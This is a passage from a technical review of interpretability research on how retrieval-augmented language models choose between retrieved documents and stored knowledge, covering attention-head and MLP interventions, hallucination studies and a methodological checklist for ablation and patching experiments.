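### Tracing an answer to its place in the document

Kahardipraja and colleagues also used the retrieval heads to predict whether an answer came from the document or the model's memory. They measured how strongly each head promoted a given word as the first token of the answer, and trained a linear probe on these measurements. To locate the word in the document, they added up the heads' attention weights, scaled by the probe's weights, and took the position with the highest total.

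| Model | Document or memory (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Correct position in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 84% |

Tracing the answer's score backwards through the whole network located the word more accurately (96% to 99%) but required an extra computation for each answer.

The test was easier than tracing answers in a deployed system. It used only false documents, and only questions for which the document's answer and the model's stored answer were both among the model's ten most likely next tokens. The stored answer generally did not appear in the document, so a probe could do well by detecting whether a word appears in the document, without detecting which source the model relied on.

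When either the document or the model's parameters would be enough to produce an answer, the probe would probably attribute the answer to the document, because the retrieval heads may promote the word even if the model would have given it without them. The method is therefore better suited to showing where the document states an answer than to showing that the model needed the document.

### Heads that change role

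In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether an attention head has the same role in different conflicts. They gave Gemma-2b false statements about capitals in two forms. One was a single sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing." The other was a coherent paragraph that described Beijing as the heart of France.

They repeated the test with the paragraph version, individually removing the four heads whose removal had most increased the probability of the document's answer in the one-sentence version. The table gives the change in this probability after each removal.

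| Head | Document's answer, sentence | Document's answer, paragraph | Stored answer, sentence | Stored answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

With a sentence, all four acted as memory heads, because removing them helped the document. With a paragraph, the last two acted as context heads. (Li and colleagues use the opposite labels in this table, naming heads after the answer that their removal promotes.)

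General damage to the model could explain some of the reversal. With a paragraph, the model almost always gives the document's answer, so almost any disturbance will make that answer less likely. But for both heads, the stored answer gained about half the probability that the document's answer lost. If removing a head only damaged the model, we would expect the lost probability to spread more widely.

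Li and colleagues also removed entire attention and MLP layers. Removing almost any layer made the stored answer less likely when there was no false statement, and more likely when there was a false paragraph. This is weaker evidence of a role change, because the stored answer's probability starts near its maximum in the first case and near zero in the second.

Fouilhé and colleagues say that heads change roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict, but the two prompts differ considerably. The paragraph prompt is longer, repeats the false answer several times and ends with an explicit question. Any of these differences could change a head's role, and Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments show that filler and question wording can each change which source a model follows. Li and colleagues would need to vary the differences separately to find out which one is responsible.

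### Why the effects of removals don't add up

Li and colleagues next removed several heads together. Removing any one of these heads alone had raised the probability of the stored answer on prompts with false paragraphs.

| Heads removed | Probability of the stored answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

Removing ten heads worked less well than removing three. Li and colleagues say this is because a head's effect depends on the vector it receives, and removing an earlier head changes that vector.

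They show how this could happen in a simplified transformer with two heads, one in each layer. The first head marks each word with the word that came before it. The second uses these marks to find what followed a phrase earlier in the text and copy it. The second head also stores facts and can output the fact associated with a subject.

Suppose that copying is stronger than recall, so the model gives the document's answer. Removing either head stops the copying, so both look like context heads. If only the first is removed, the second has nothing to copy, and the model answers with the second head's stored fact. Removing both heads therefore removes the stored answer as well. The example proves that non-additive effects can arise when one head does two jobs, but not that this happened in Gemma.

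The example also shows a problem with scoring heads one at a time. Jin and colleagues hold all other heads fixed when they score a head, but when they remove heads, removing earlier ones changes the outputs of later ones.

Li and colleagues address this by running the model twice. They select heads that have the desired effect in every type of conflict, save those heads' outputs from an unmodified run, and add scaled copies of them in a second run. They chose the heads using only questions about capitals, then tested the method on six relations. The table gives the average percentage of correct stored answers when the prompt contained a false sentence or a false paragraph.

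| Model | No intervention (sentence / paragraph) | Jin and colleagues' removal | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 11.3 / 0.2 | 41.1 / 42.4 | 75.3 / 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 25.9 / 0.2 | 82.0 / 54.5 | 82.5 / 83.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.0 / 0.4 | 78.1 / 39.2 | 84.2 / 84.7 |

For the two Llama models, simple removal works nearly as well as the two-run method with false sentences, the kind of conflict in which Jin and colleagues found their heads, but much less well with paragraphs. The two-run method works about equally well with both, so some heads have consistent effects across conflicts and relations. However, Li and colleagues tuned the scaling factors on a validation set and could multiply the saved outputs by as much as five. The results therefore show that these heads can control the answer, but not that they determine it in normal operation.

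### Different copying heads for different words

The heads that copy can change even within one answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, hid a short passage in a long text and asked models to reproduce it. At each generation step, they counted a head as copying if it attended most to a token in the hidden passage and the model then generated that token.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of about 13 heads were copying at each step, but 238 did so at least once. When Lin and colleagues removed the heads that were copying at each step, accuracy fell much further than when they removed a similar number from a fixed list of the best copying heads overall. Some of this difference follows from the design, since the first method removed exactly the heads they had identified as copying at each token.

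They conclude that even a long fixed list misses most of the copying heads, but their own numbers suggest otherwise. They measured the overlap between the heads copying at a step, $A$, and the fixed list, $F$, as

$$J = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|A \cup F|}$$

The score fell from 0.35 for a list of 20 heads to 0.12 for a list of 100, which they interpret as evidence that the longer list doesn't cover the copying heads either. But a list of 100 that contained all 13 copying heads would score only 13/100, or 0.13, so the longer list must have contained nearly all of them. The score of 0.35 means that the list of 20 contained about two thirds.

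A better description is that Llama has around 100 heads that can copy, and uses a different few for each token. This also fits the results of Kahardipraja and colleagues, who removed up to 100 heads. But this variation between tokens limits their tracing method, which they tested only on the first token of each answer.

### A set of heads, not a switch

Some attention heads do not act as fixed switches between sources. Removing a fixed switch would move answers towards the same source in every kind of conflict, but this did not happen for two of the four heads that Li and colleagues tested. Removing a fixed switch would also leave the model able to use either source when only one was available. Kahardipraja and colleagues' context heads fail this condition as a group, because the model also needs them to answer without a document.

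The evidence supports the weaker claim that certain sets of heads are causally important for using documents or memory on a given kind of question. Removing these heads has large effects that removing random heads doesn't, and those effects often carry over to other datasets and relations. The effects carry over best when the new prompts resemble those used to choose the heads.

Heads may also be less specialised for real-world facts. Pham and colleagues studied conflicts within the memory of models they trained, and found that heads favouring only one of the competing answers were far more common for invented biographies than for real-world facts.

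The labels "memory head" and "context head" are least useful when the document agrees with memory. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one statement that matched its stored answer and one that contradicted it. The model gave the matching answer 97.6% of the time, and attention knockouts indicated that it was copying the answer from the matching statement rather than recalling it from the subject. It therefore produced its stored answer through the route that context heads normally serve.

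Removing context heads therefore gives only weak evidence about where a single answer came from. If the answer changes, the removal may have stopped the model from processing the question rather than the document. If the answer stays the same, it may have come from memory, or other heads may have taken over the copying.

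## Testing on real retrieved passages and longer answers

Most of the experiments so far, including those on passages that ATLAS retrieved, used short or simple documents and answers of a word or two. Deployed systems often give the generator several passages, some of them irrelevant, and it writes a paragraph in response. A researcher then has to decide which word of the answer to trace and how to divide the passages, and the number of runs grows quickly.

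### Which word to trace

Most words in a long answer reveal little about its source. The model can predict many of them from grammar, and it can copy a second mention of "Ledger" from the first. A model that reasons before answering can likewise copy its final answer from that reasoning. The most useful word is usually the first one where the document's answer and the stored answer differ.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes an automatic way to find words that depend on the documents. It keeps the answer fixed and compares the model's predictions for each word with and without the documents. One suitable measure is the KL divergence:

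$$D_i = \sum_v P^i_{\text{ctx}}(v)\,\log\frac{P^i_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P^i_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over all the words the model could write at step $i$. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the documents raise the probability of "Ledger" from 0.10 to 0.90. The divergence is then 1.76. If the probability was already 0.85 without the documents, the divergence is only 0.01. The method therefore skips words the model could have supplied from memory. A study that traces only the selected words will make the model look more dependent on its documents than it is.

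Van Dort and Heuss traced the citation marker instead, and measured how far the model scored it above a full stop. The marker is the same in every answer, so results are easy to average across answers, but tracing it explains how the model produces the citation rather than the fact.

### Grouping the text and limiting the cost

Positions in real passages don't line up, so researchers usually group tokens into sentences or larger chunks. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) instead uses GPT-4o to split the passages into single statements. This gives tidy units, but the model being tested then receives rewritten text, so the results may not hold for the original passages.

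Grouping tokens into sentences also saves computation. With 1,000 tokens of retrieved text and a 32-layer model, patching every position at every layer takes 32,000 runs for a single answer word. Patching 50 sentences at every layer takes 1,600. Deleting one sentence at a time takes only 50 runs plus a baseline, but deleting every pair of sentences takes another 1,225.

Several methods estimate the effects of deletions with less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that an earlier method needed at least 32 runs per answer, while its own, which learns to use attention weights, needs less computation than one extra run. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) proves that $O(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon)$ evaluations are enough to estimate the effect of deleting each piece on its own to within an error $\varepsilon$, regardless of the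 number of pieces.

Single deletions can miss a passage's contribution, even when their effects are estimated with less computation. If two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that divides each piece's positive effect by the total for all $k$ pieces. The rule labels a piece as support from the context if its share is at least $1/k$, and treats the rest as covered mainly by memory. It would count both duplicate passages as memory if their effects were zero. Because the rule compares the pieces with one another and not with memory, it can also mislabel pieces that do have an effect. If deleting four pieces lowered the answer's log-probability by 5, 1, 1 and 1, the rule would assign the last three to memory, although the answer depended on each of them.

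Deleting text from a passage can also help find the model components that respond to it. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removes the most relevant sentence and ranks attention heads and MLPs by how much their outputs change. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the top-ranked heads were mostly in the higher layers. A large change in a head's output, like a large attention weight, doesn't show that the answer depends on that head.

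### ReDeEP and errors from memory

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied hallucinations in RAG, which they define as statements that the retrieved text contradicts or doesn't support, even though that text is accurate and relevant. They examined Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, where human annotators had marked the hallucinations in responses to question-answering, summarization and data-to-text tasks.

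They calculated two scores for each word of a response and averaged them over the whole response:

- **The external context score** is calculated for each head. It takes the 10% of context tokens to which the head attends most and measures how similar their final-layer vectors are to the vector at the current position in the response.
- **The parametric knowledge score** is calculated for each MLP. It translates the residual stream into word probabilities before and after the MLP, and measures how much they differ.

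Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Late MLPs had higher knowledge scores on hallucinated responses. The heads most closely associated with hallucination tended to be copying heads, which pass on the tokens they attend to.

These scores measure less than their names suggest. An MLP that changes the predicted word may be processing an answer from the document, as Farahani and Johansson found in ATLAS. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object in *LUMINA* that Sun and colleagues never showed that the scores measure the use of context or memory. Averaging the scores over a response also hides whether a high score came before or after an error. Every word after a wrong one depends on it, so a high score may be a result of the error. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports internal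 features in Llama 3.1 8B that become active only during or after the hallucinated words, which is too late to prevent them.

Sun and colleagues therefore ran two separate interventions, replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and multiplying the contribution of five late MLPs by ten. As controls, they did the same to nearby heads in the same layers and to MLPs in adjacent layers. They measured the loss on truthful responses, which rises as the model assigns those responses less probability. Disturbing the selected heads and MLPs changed the loss significantly more than disturbing the controls. Because the controls were at similar depths, depth is unlikely to explain the difference.

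This is good evidence that the selected components affect how likely the model is to write truthful responses, but much weaker evidence that they cause hallucinations. The loss rises whether the model would write an invented fact, a refusal or nonsense instead. Random attention also prevents the heads from reading the question and the response so far, as well as the document. And a tenfold increase in an MLP's contribution reveals little about the smaller differences between ordinary truthful and hallucinated responses.

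A better test would start from hallucinated responses and check whether weakening the MLPs corrects them. Sun and colleagues came close with a method that computes hallucination scores as the model writes. When a score is high, the method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late MLPs, scaling them by 5 and 0.2 respectively on RAGTruth. They used GPT-4o to compare the responses for truthfulness, and they report some reduction in hallucinations. But the judging prompt labelled the two answers "AARF", the method's name, and "Baseline", so GPT-4o could tell which answer came from the method. The method also changes heads and MLPs together, so the improvement might not come from reducing the influence of memory.

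In a follow-up, they found that the attention heads had attended to the relevant part of the context in 77.5% of the hallucinated cases they checked. They conclude that the model usually finds the information and loses it later, which complicates the idea that it ignores the document.

### Newer tests of the memory account

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar MLP intervention on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They scaled selected middle-to-late MLPs to between 0 and 1.25 times normal strength and measured the loss on both "unfaithful" and "faithful" answers. Weakening the MLPs made the unfaithful answers less likely, and strengthening them had the opposite effect.

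However, the unfaithful answers are closed-book answers that contradict the document, not errors the model made while reading it, so the result shows that these MLPs support stored answers. The faithful answers, which are closed-book answers that agree with the document, would help show whether the effect is specific to conflicts. But the appendix reports in one paragraph that weakening the MLPs made these answers more likely, and in another that it made them slightly less likely.

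Huang and colleagues' tests of generated answers are more useful. They gave the model documents that contradicted its closed-book answers and switched off eight MLPs. Averaged over six question sets, the score for giving the document's answer rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, and the score for giving the closed-book answer fell from 10.9% to 6.3%. This supports the view that late MLPs can make a model favor its closed-book answer over an accurate document. But the choice of MLPs seems to matter less than these figures suggest. When they also trained the models to use documents, the score for the closed-book answer was 6.2% with the selected MLPs switched off, 7.2% with random ones off, and 7.0% with none off. Switching off ten of the selected MLPs sharply reduced the use of the document, so these layers do more than recall facts.

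In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) recalculated Sun and colleagues' scores for Qwen3-0.6b on questions about financial reports. Late MLPs again scored higher on hallucinated responses, but the link between context scores and copying heads disappeared. Tan and colleagues also used Qwen's scores to detect hallucinations written by GPT-4.1 mini, which worked about as well as detecting Qwen's own, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 75.4% and 74.7%. Qwen's internal states can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini's words came from the context or from its parameters, so a score can detect hallucinations without identifying their source.

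None of these newer studies repeated the test with random attention in copying heads, so that half of Sun and colleagues' causal evidence still comes from Llama-2-7B.

### Attribution graphs and errors from retrieved text

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) seem to conclude the opposite, that models make mistakes because they rely too much on retrieved text. They had LLaMA-3 8B Instruct reason step by step through questions that require facts from several passages, and used Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to mark the answers. They then built attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of three question sets.

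An attribution graph maps how information at each token contributes to later tokens and finally to a chosen output. To build one, Guo and colleagues replaced each MLP with a transcoder, which approximates the MLP using a small number of active units. They also fixed the attention weights at their values from the original run. These changes make the contributions linear, so the team could add them up for each pair of tokens.

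Fixing attention leaves out how the model chose what to read. If $v_j$ is the vector a head receives from position $j$ and $A_j$ is its attention weight there, a change in the input alters the head's output by

$$\Delta o = \sum_j A_j\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\,v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_j\,\Delta v_j$$

The graph includes only the first term. It can show that a name travelled from a distracting passage to the answer, but not that the question's wording led the head to attend to that passage. This omission is serious when passages compete, because choosing the wrong one may be the main mistake. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes frozen attention as part of the standard method, so the omission isn't specific to this study.

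Correct answers had graphs with longer paths and more connections. In the graphs of wrong answers, information flow concentrated on a few tokens. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen-3 8B. But they don't report matching the answers for length, and a longer chain of reasoning could produce longer paths by itself.

To study distraction, Guo and colleagues used 667 questions whose passages included both supporting and irrelevant text. Correct answers had more attribution between tokens within the question. Wrong answers had more attribution from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text, which they interpret as overreliance on that text. But this attribution measures the question's contribution rather than the passages', and words that match a passage can also come from the model's memory.

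### Changing the attention

Guo and colleagues then changed the model's attention directly, which is a separate experiment from the graphs. They made three changes together:

| Attention they changed | Layers | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Between question tokens | Lower | 1.5 |
| From any token to the passages | Lower | 0.5 |
| From the question to the generated text | Higher | 1.5 |

Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers. All the changes were made at once, so the gain might come entirely from strengthening the question and not from weakening the passages. The paper also reports no comparison with random changes of the same size, and the intervention was tested only on LLaMA-3 8B.

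If the direction means the same as in the second row, the third change strengthens the question's attention to later words. That would do nothing, because the model's mask already blocks this attention. The intended change may have been to strengthen attention from the generated text back to the question.

Their examples also leave the source of the improved answers unclear. One question asked when Allied troops landed in the region bordering the Sahel. The original model replied that the context mentioned Operation Torch but didn't give the date. The modified model answered 8 November 1942. It may have used the passages better, or it may have recalled a famous date after the intervention weakened its attention to them, and accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

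### Why the two accounts can both be right

The studies define their terms differently:

| | Sun and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A statement the retrieved text contradicts or doesn't support | A final answer the judge marks wrong |
| Evidence | Accurate and relevant text | Supporting and distracting passages in the intervention |
| Outcome of the intervention | Loss on truthful responses | Share of correct answers |

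These definitions can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. The next table applies both to a question with mixed passages:

| Source of the answer | Unsupported by the text? | Wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting passage | No | No |
| Distracting passage | No | Yes |
| Memory, correct but missing from the passages | Yes | No |
| Memory, incorrect and missing from the passages | Yes | Yes |

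Only Guo and colleagues count an answer copied from a distracting passage as an error, and only Sun and colleagues count a correct answer that the model recalls without support from the passages. The two groups therefore studied sets of mistakes that only partly overlap, so it isn't surprising that they attribute them to different sources.

The same model can probably make both kinds of mistake. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 59% when distracting passages were added, and to 56% when the context contradicted the model's memory. The study's examples also suggest that irrelevant passages prompt the model to recall irrelevant facts, in which case a distracting passage would cause an error that comes from memory.

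### An experiment to compare them

To compare the accounts directly, a researcher would need questions for which memory, the supporting passage and the distracting passage each give a different answer. Suppose a model's memory gives Dublin as a poet's birthplace, the supporting passage has been edited to give Lyon, and a distracting passage about another poet gives Oslo. Lyon counts as correct, while Dublin would suggest that the answer came from memory and Oslo that it came from the distracting passage.

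The researcher would collect the wrong answers and apply two interventions separately, weakening the late MLPs in one run and early attention to the passages in another. The two accounts predict different corrections:

| Original answer | Weaker late MLPs | Weaker early attention to the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, from memory | Lyon becomes more likely if Sun and colleagues are right | Dublin probably becomes more likely |
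| Oslo, from the distracting passage | Little change | Lyon becomes more likely if Guo and colleagues are right |

The experiment should measure the probabilities of all three cities at the first word where the answers differ, and record the full generated answer. If weakening attention changed the answer from Oslo to Dublin instead of Lyon, the model would have switched from one wrong source to another. On a question where memory was right, the same shift to memory would look like better use of the evidence.

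Repeating the test without the distracting passage would show whether that passage had encouraged the model to answer from memory. If the model then answered "Dublin" less often, the passage must have prompted some of the errors from memory. Learning which mistake is more common in practice would require naturally retrieved passages in which the three answers already differ.

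## Checking that the intervention shows what it seems to show

Suppose the document and the model's memory both give Stockholm as the capital of Sweden. A researcher asks the question four times, with and without the document, and with and without the MLPs that recall the fact:

| | Memory working | Memory silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | Stockholm | Stockholm |
| No document | Stockholm | Another answer |

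Removing only the document or silencing only memory doesn't change the answer, but removing both sources makes it disappear. Someone who tested just one source might therefore conclude that it played no part, which can't be true of both.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, the breakage is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, although it would have broken the bottle had she missed. Philosophers call this preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that a "but-for" test, which checks whether the outcome would have happened without one particular cause, fails in both cases.

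The four answers can't distinguish the two cases. A model that copies "Stockholm" while suppressing its own recall would give the same answers as a model that uses both sources. The log-odds of Stockholm against all other answers can reveal more, as these invented numbers show:

| Sources available | Contributions add up | Memory is only a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Document and memory | 7 | 2 |
| Document only | 2 | 2 |
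| Memory only | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | −3 | −3 |

Both models answer Stockholm unless both sources are missing. In the first model, removing either source lowers the log-odds by 5, so both contribute. In the second, removing either one changes nothing. Mueller expects that the effects of causes in neural networks will often add up, and notes that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although researchers had already found cases of preemption.

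The bottom-right cell of the first table also shows whether the intervention suppresses the model's memory. If the model still answers Stockholm with no document and the intervention applied, the intervention hasn't suppressed that memory.

### What conflict tests leave out

Changing the document's answer to Milan avoids the problem, because the two sources then give different answers. But the contradiction may change how the model works. A model that follows the document in 90% of conflicts doesn't necessarily get 90% of its other answers from documents. Jin and colleagues found that when a statement agreed with GPT-2 XL's stored answer, the model copied the answer from the statement. A conflict test can't detect this, because its documents always contradict the stored answer.

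Retrieved context and parametric knowledge probably agree on most well-known facts, since language models and document collections draw on much of the same public text. Conflict tests also tend to use an unusual sample of questions. After Paraselli and colleagues dropped the questions their models couldn't answer unaided, about 3% to 7% of their 37,970 pairs of entities and false statements remained, depending on the model.

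### Comparing with matched components

If removing ten context heads lowers the share of answers taken from the document by 40 percentage points, but removing ten other heads lowers it by 35, most of the effect is general damage to the model. The comparison heads should be in similar layers and have outputs of similar size, because removing heads that do almost nothing wouldn't show how much general damage to expect.

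A circuit is a set of components thought to perform a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores a circuit's necessity as the drop in accuracy from removing it minus the drop from removing a control set. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the 20 connections that seemed most important for judging whether something is animate. A score for how much of the original behaviour survived fell below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 connections did far less damage.

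### Restoring as well as removing

A removal test can miss a component that matters, and so can a restoration test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains this with two components, A and B, that feed a third:

| How the answer depends on A and B | Removing A alone | Restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | Answer lost | Answer doesn't return |
| Needs either one | Answer stays | Answer returns |

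Copying a name from a document may need both a component that finds the relevant sentence and one that copies the name. Restoring either alone would then have no effect, so a researcher who tried only restoration would miss both. When the document and the model's memory agree, either can supply the answer alone, so restoration is a better test than removal, which may leave the answer unchanged.

Restoration can also lead researchers to credit the wrong part of the network. The same guide gives the example of a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies information about "Nobel" to the word "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output brings back the answer, because that output already reflects the information the head copied. In RAG, restoring the last position's state near the end of the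 network has the same problem, whether the answer came from the retrieved context or the model's parametric knowledge.

Newer studies often use both tests. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models match verbs to their subjects, calls a component necessary if replacing its output with an average nearly eliminates the model's preference for the right verb. It calls a component sufficient if swapping its output between a singular and a plural sentence shifts the predicted verb accordingly.

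### Using states the model could reach

Replacing a model's activations with zeros, averages or noise can put the model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which two neurons' joint values always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a value they never take.

Zhang and Nanda found a misleading result of this kind in GPT-2 small. One attention head in the first layer normally helps the model notice that a name has been repeated. The head appeared to hurt performance when they corrupted the name with noise, but not when they replaced it with another name.

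*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common interventions produce unnatural states, and separates the harmless cases from the "pernicious" ones. In harmless cases, whatever is unnatural about the state doesn't affect later layers. In pernicious cases, the state activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, and that pathway can produce the answer the researcher expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that the two are hard to tell apart because nobody knows a real network's true mechanism, so researchers can't check the result against it.

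Copying values from a run on another real document reduces the risk of putting the model in an unnatural state but doesn't eliminate it. If one head's output comes from a document about Milan and all the others come from one about Stockholm, each value is natural but the combination may never occur. Repeating the intervention at several strengths helps, because an effect that appears only at many times the natural strength is weak evidence about how the model normally works. One example is the return to memory that Farahani and colleagues produced with a vector scaled up 30-fold.

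### Removing components together

When a researcher removes one component, others may make up for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the score (logit) of the model's original top answer.

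After a layer was removed, a later attention layer often added more to the top answer's score. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. When the removed layer was a middle one, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer adds 2.0 to the score for Stockholm and later layers restore 1.4 after its removal, the score falls by only 0.6, and the layer looks less than a third as important as it was.

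Earlier researchers suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, causes models to learn to compensate. McGrath and colleagues saw compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

The rest of the model can also compensate when heads that copy from the context are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten such heads from GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Just over half of that came from MLPs and other heads outside a group already known to respond to copying. A study that removes a few of these copying heads may therefore underestimate how much the model uses the document.

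The standard remedy is to remove the main components first, then test the others again. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary, where researchers had identified eight backup heads. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely distinguished the backups from other heads, with a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94.

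Testing every combination of components is impossible in a large model, so Mueller suggests building a set greedily, adding one component at a time. A joint effect much larger than the sum of the separate effects is a sign that the components compensate for each other. The joint effect can also be smaller. Li and colleagues found that removing ten heads had less effect than removing three.

It is unclear whether backup components switch on only when needed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that they respond all the time, in proportion to changes in their input. On this view, removing a component entirely is one large change, and testing only that change can't distinguish a proportional response from a switch.

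*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) provides some support for the proportional view. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the network tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added, even without an intervention. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

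They suggest this helps explain why steering requires such large vectors. If so, Farahani and colleagues may have needed a 30-fold push partly because of the model's ordinary corrections. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, so results on compensation in GPT-2 may not apply to newer models.

### Counting answers that match neither source

A log-ratio can make a damaged model look as if it has switched sources. Suppose that the document says Milan and an intervention changes the probabilities like this:

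| | P(Milan) | P(Stockholm) | P(anything else) | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.50 |
| After | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.22 |

The probability of Stockholm, the answer from memory, rises by only 0.03, and the model will almost always output something else. The log-ratio falls by 4.28, which makes the move towards memory look large.

Paraselli and colleagues checked for this by counting replies that matched neither the document nor memory. The rate stayed below 10% in every model when they blocked attention to the document. When they switched off MLPs, the rate rose in Ministral, so they recalculated the result without those replies and found the same trend. Excluding replies after an intervention can introduce bias if the intervention affects some questions more than others, so a study should report the results with and without them.

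### Trying other wordings and datasets

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between two prompts. If a researcher swaps "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find the parts of the model that distinguish the two leaders. It will miss the parts that establish that the answer should be a country, because the model uses them equally on both prompts.

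A narrow dataset can also make two different components look interchangeable. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geography terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help the model name countries. The two may always be active together on questions about capitals, but a question about rivers or elections would activate only one of them.

Researchers should choose components on one set of questions and test them on another that differs in a known way, such as in wording, relation or document length. Some attention heads play a different role when the document is a paragraph instead of one sentence, so testing on more questions from the same template isn't enough.

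### Measuring uncertainty

Even a large average effect can be unreliable if it comes from a few questions. On questions about who designed a building, Ministral-3-8B answered from memory 30 percentage points more often when given a picture of the building than when given its name. But only ten questions passed the filter, and Paraselli and colleagues' 95% interval for the gap runs from 0 to 60 points.

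Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts standard statistics to these experiments. The researcher first specifies which prompts and interventions the claim covers, and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, the true average lies within

$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, that is ±0.19 for 50 prompts, the number Wadhwa and colleagues traced, and ±0.04 for 1,000. This is a cautious bound, and scores that vary little allow much narrower intervals.

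The formula fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. The simplest version is wide, about ±0.09 after 1,000 tests. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, a version that adapts to the variation in the scores gave about ±0.005 after 2,000 tests, compared with ±0.07 for the simplest version.

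Searching many components can also produce false positives. If a researcher tests all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B at the 5% level and none of them matters, about 51 will still appear significant. The researcher can divide the 5% threshold by the number of heads tested, or test the selected heads on new questions.

These intervals also require the tests to be independent. In Yu, Merullo and Pavlick's experiment on capitals, many prompts share a country, so treating every prompt as separate evidence would make the interval too narrow. The interval should come from resampling countries instead of prompts.

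A narrow interval applies only to the intervention the researcher chose. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it, swapping some internal values between images in both. The two agreed 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 56% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also cautions that statistics can't establish whether the score captures the model's real mechanism.

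### A checklist for published claims

1. Do the document and memory disagree in the test? If so, the claim covers only conflicts. If they agree, did the researchers also remove both sources together?
2. Did they corrupt the same text in the runs they compare, and block indirect routes as well as the direct one?
3. How much larger is the effect than the effect of changing matched components?
4. Did they test both removal and restoration?
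5. Does the effect remain when they use values from real runs, at normal strength?
6. Did they remove components together and then test the remaining ones again?
7. How many answers matched neither source?
8. Did they choose the components on one set of questions and test them on a different kind?
9. How wide is the uncertainty interval, and does it account for every component they searched?

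## Tracing across the retriever

Every intervention so far starts with the documents already in the prompt. In a working system, a retriever uses the question to choose them, so changing the question can change the answer in two ways. The generator may respond differently to the same documents, or it may receive different ones.

The retriever's scores vary smoothly with the question's vector, but the system keeps only the few highest-scoring documents. It passes their text to the generator, which turns it into new vectors. In most systems, the generator doesn't receive the retriever's vectors or scores.

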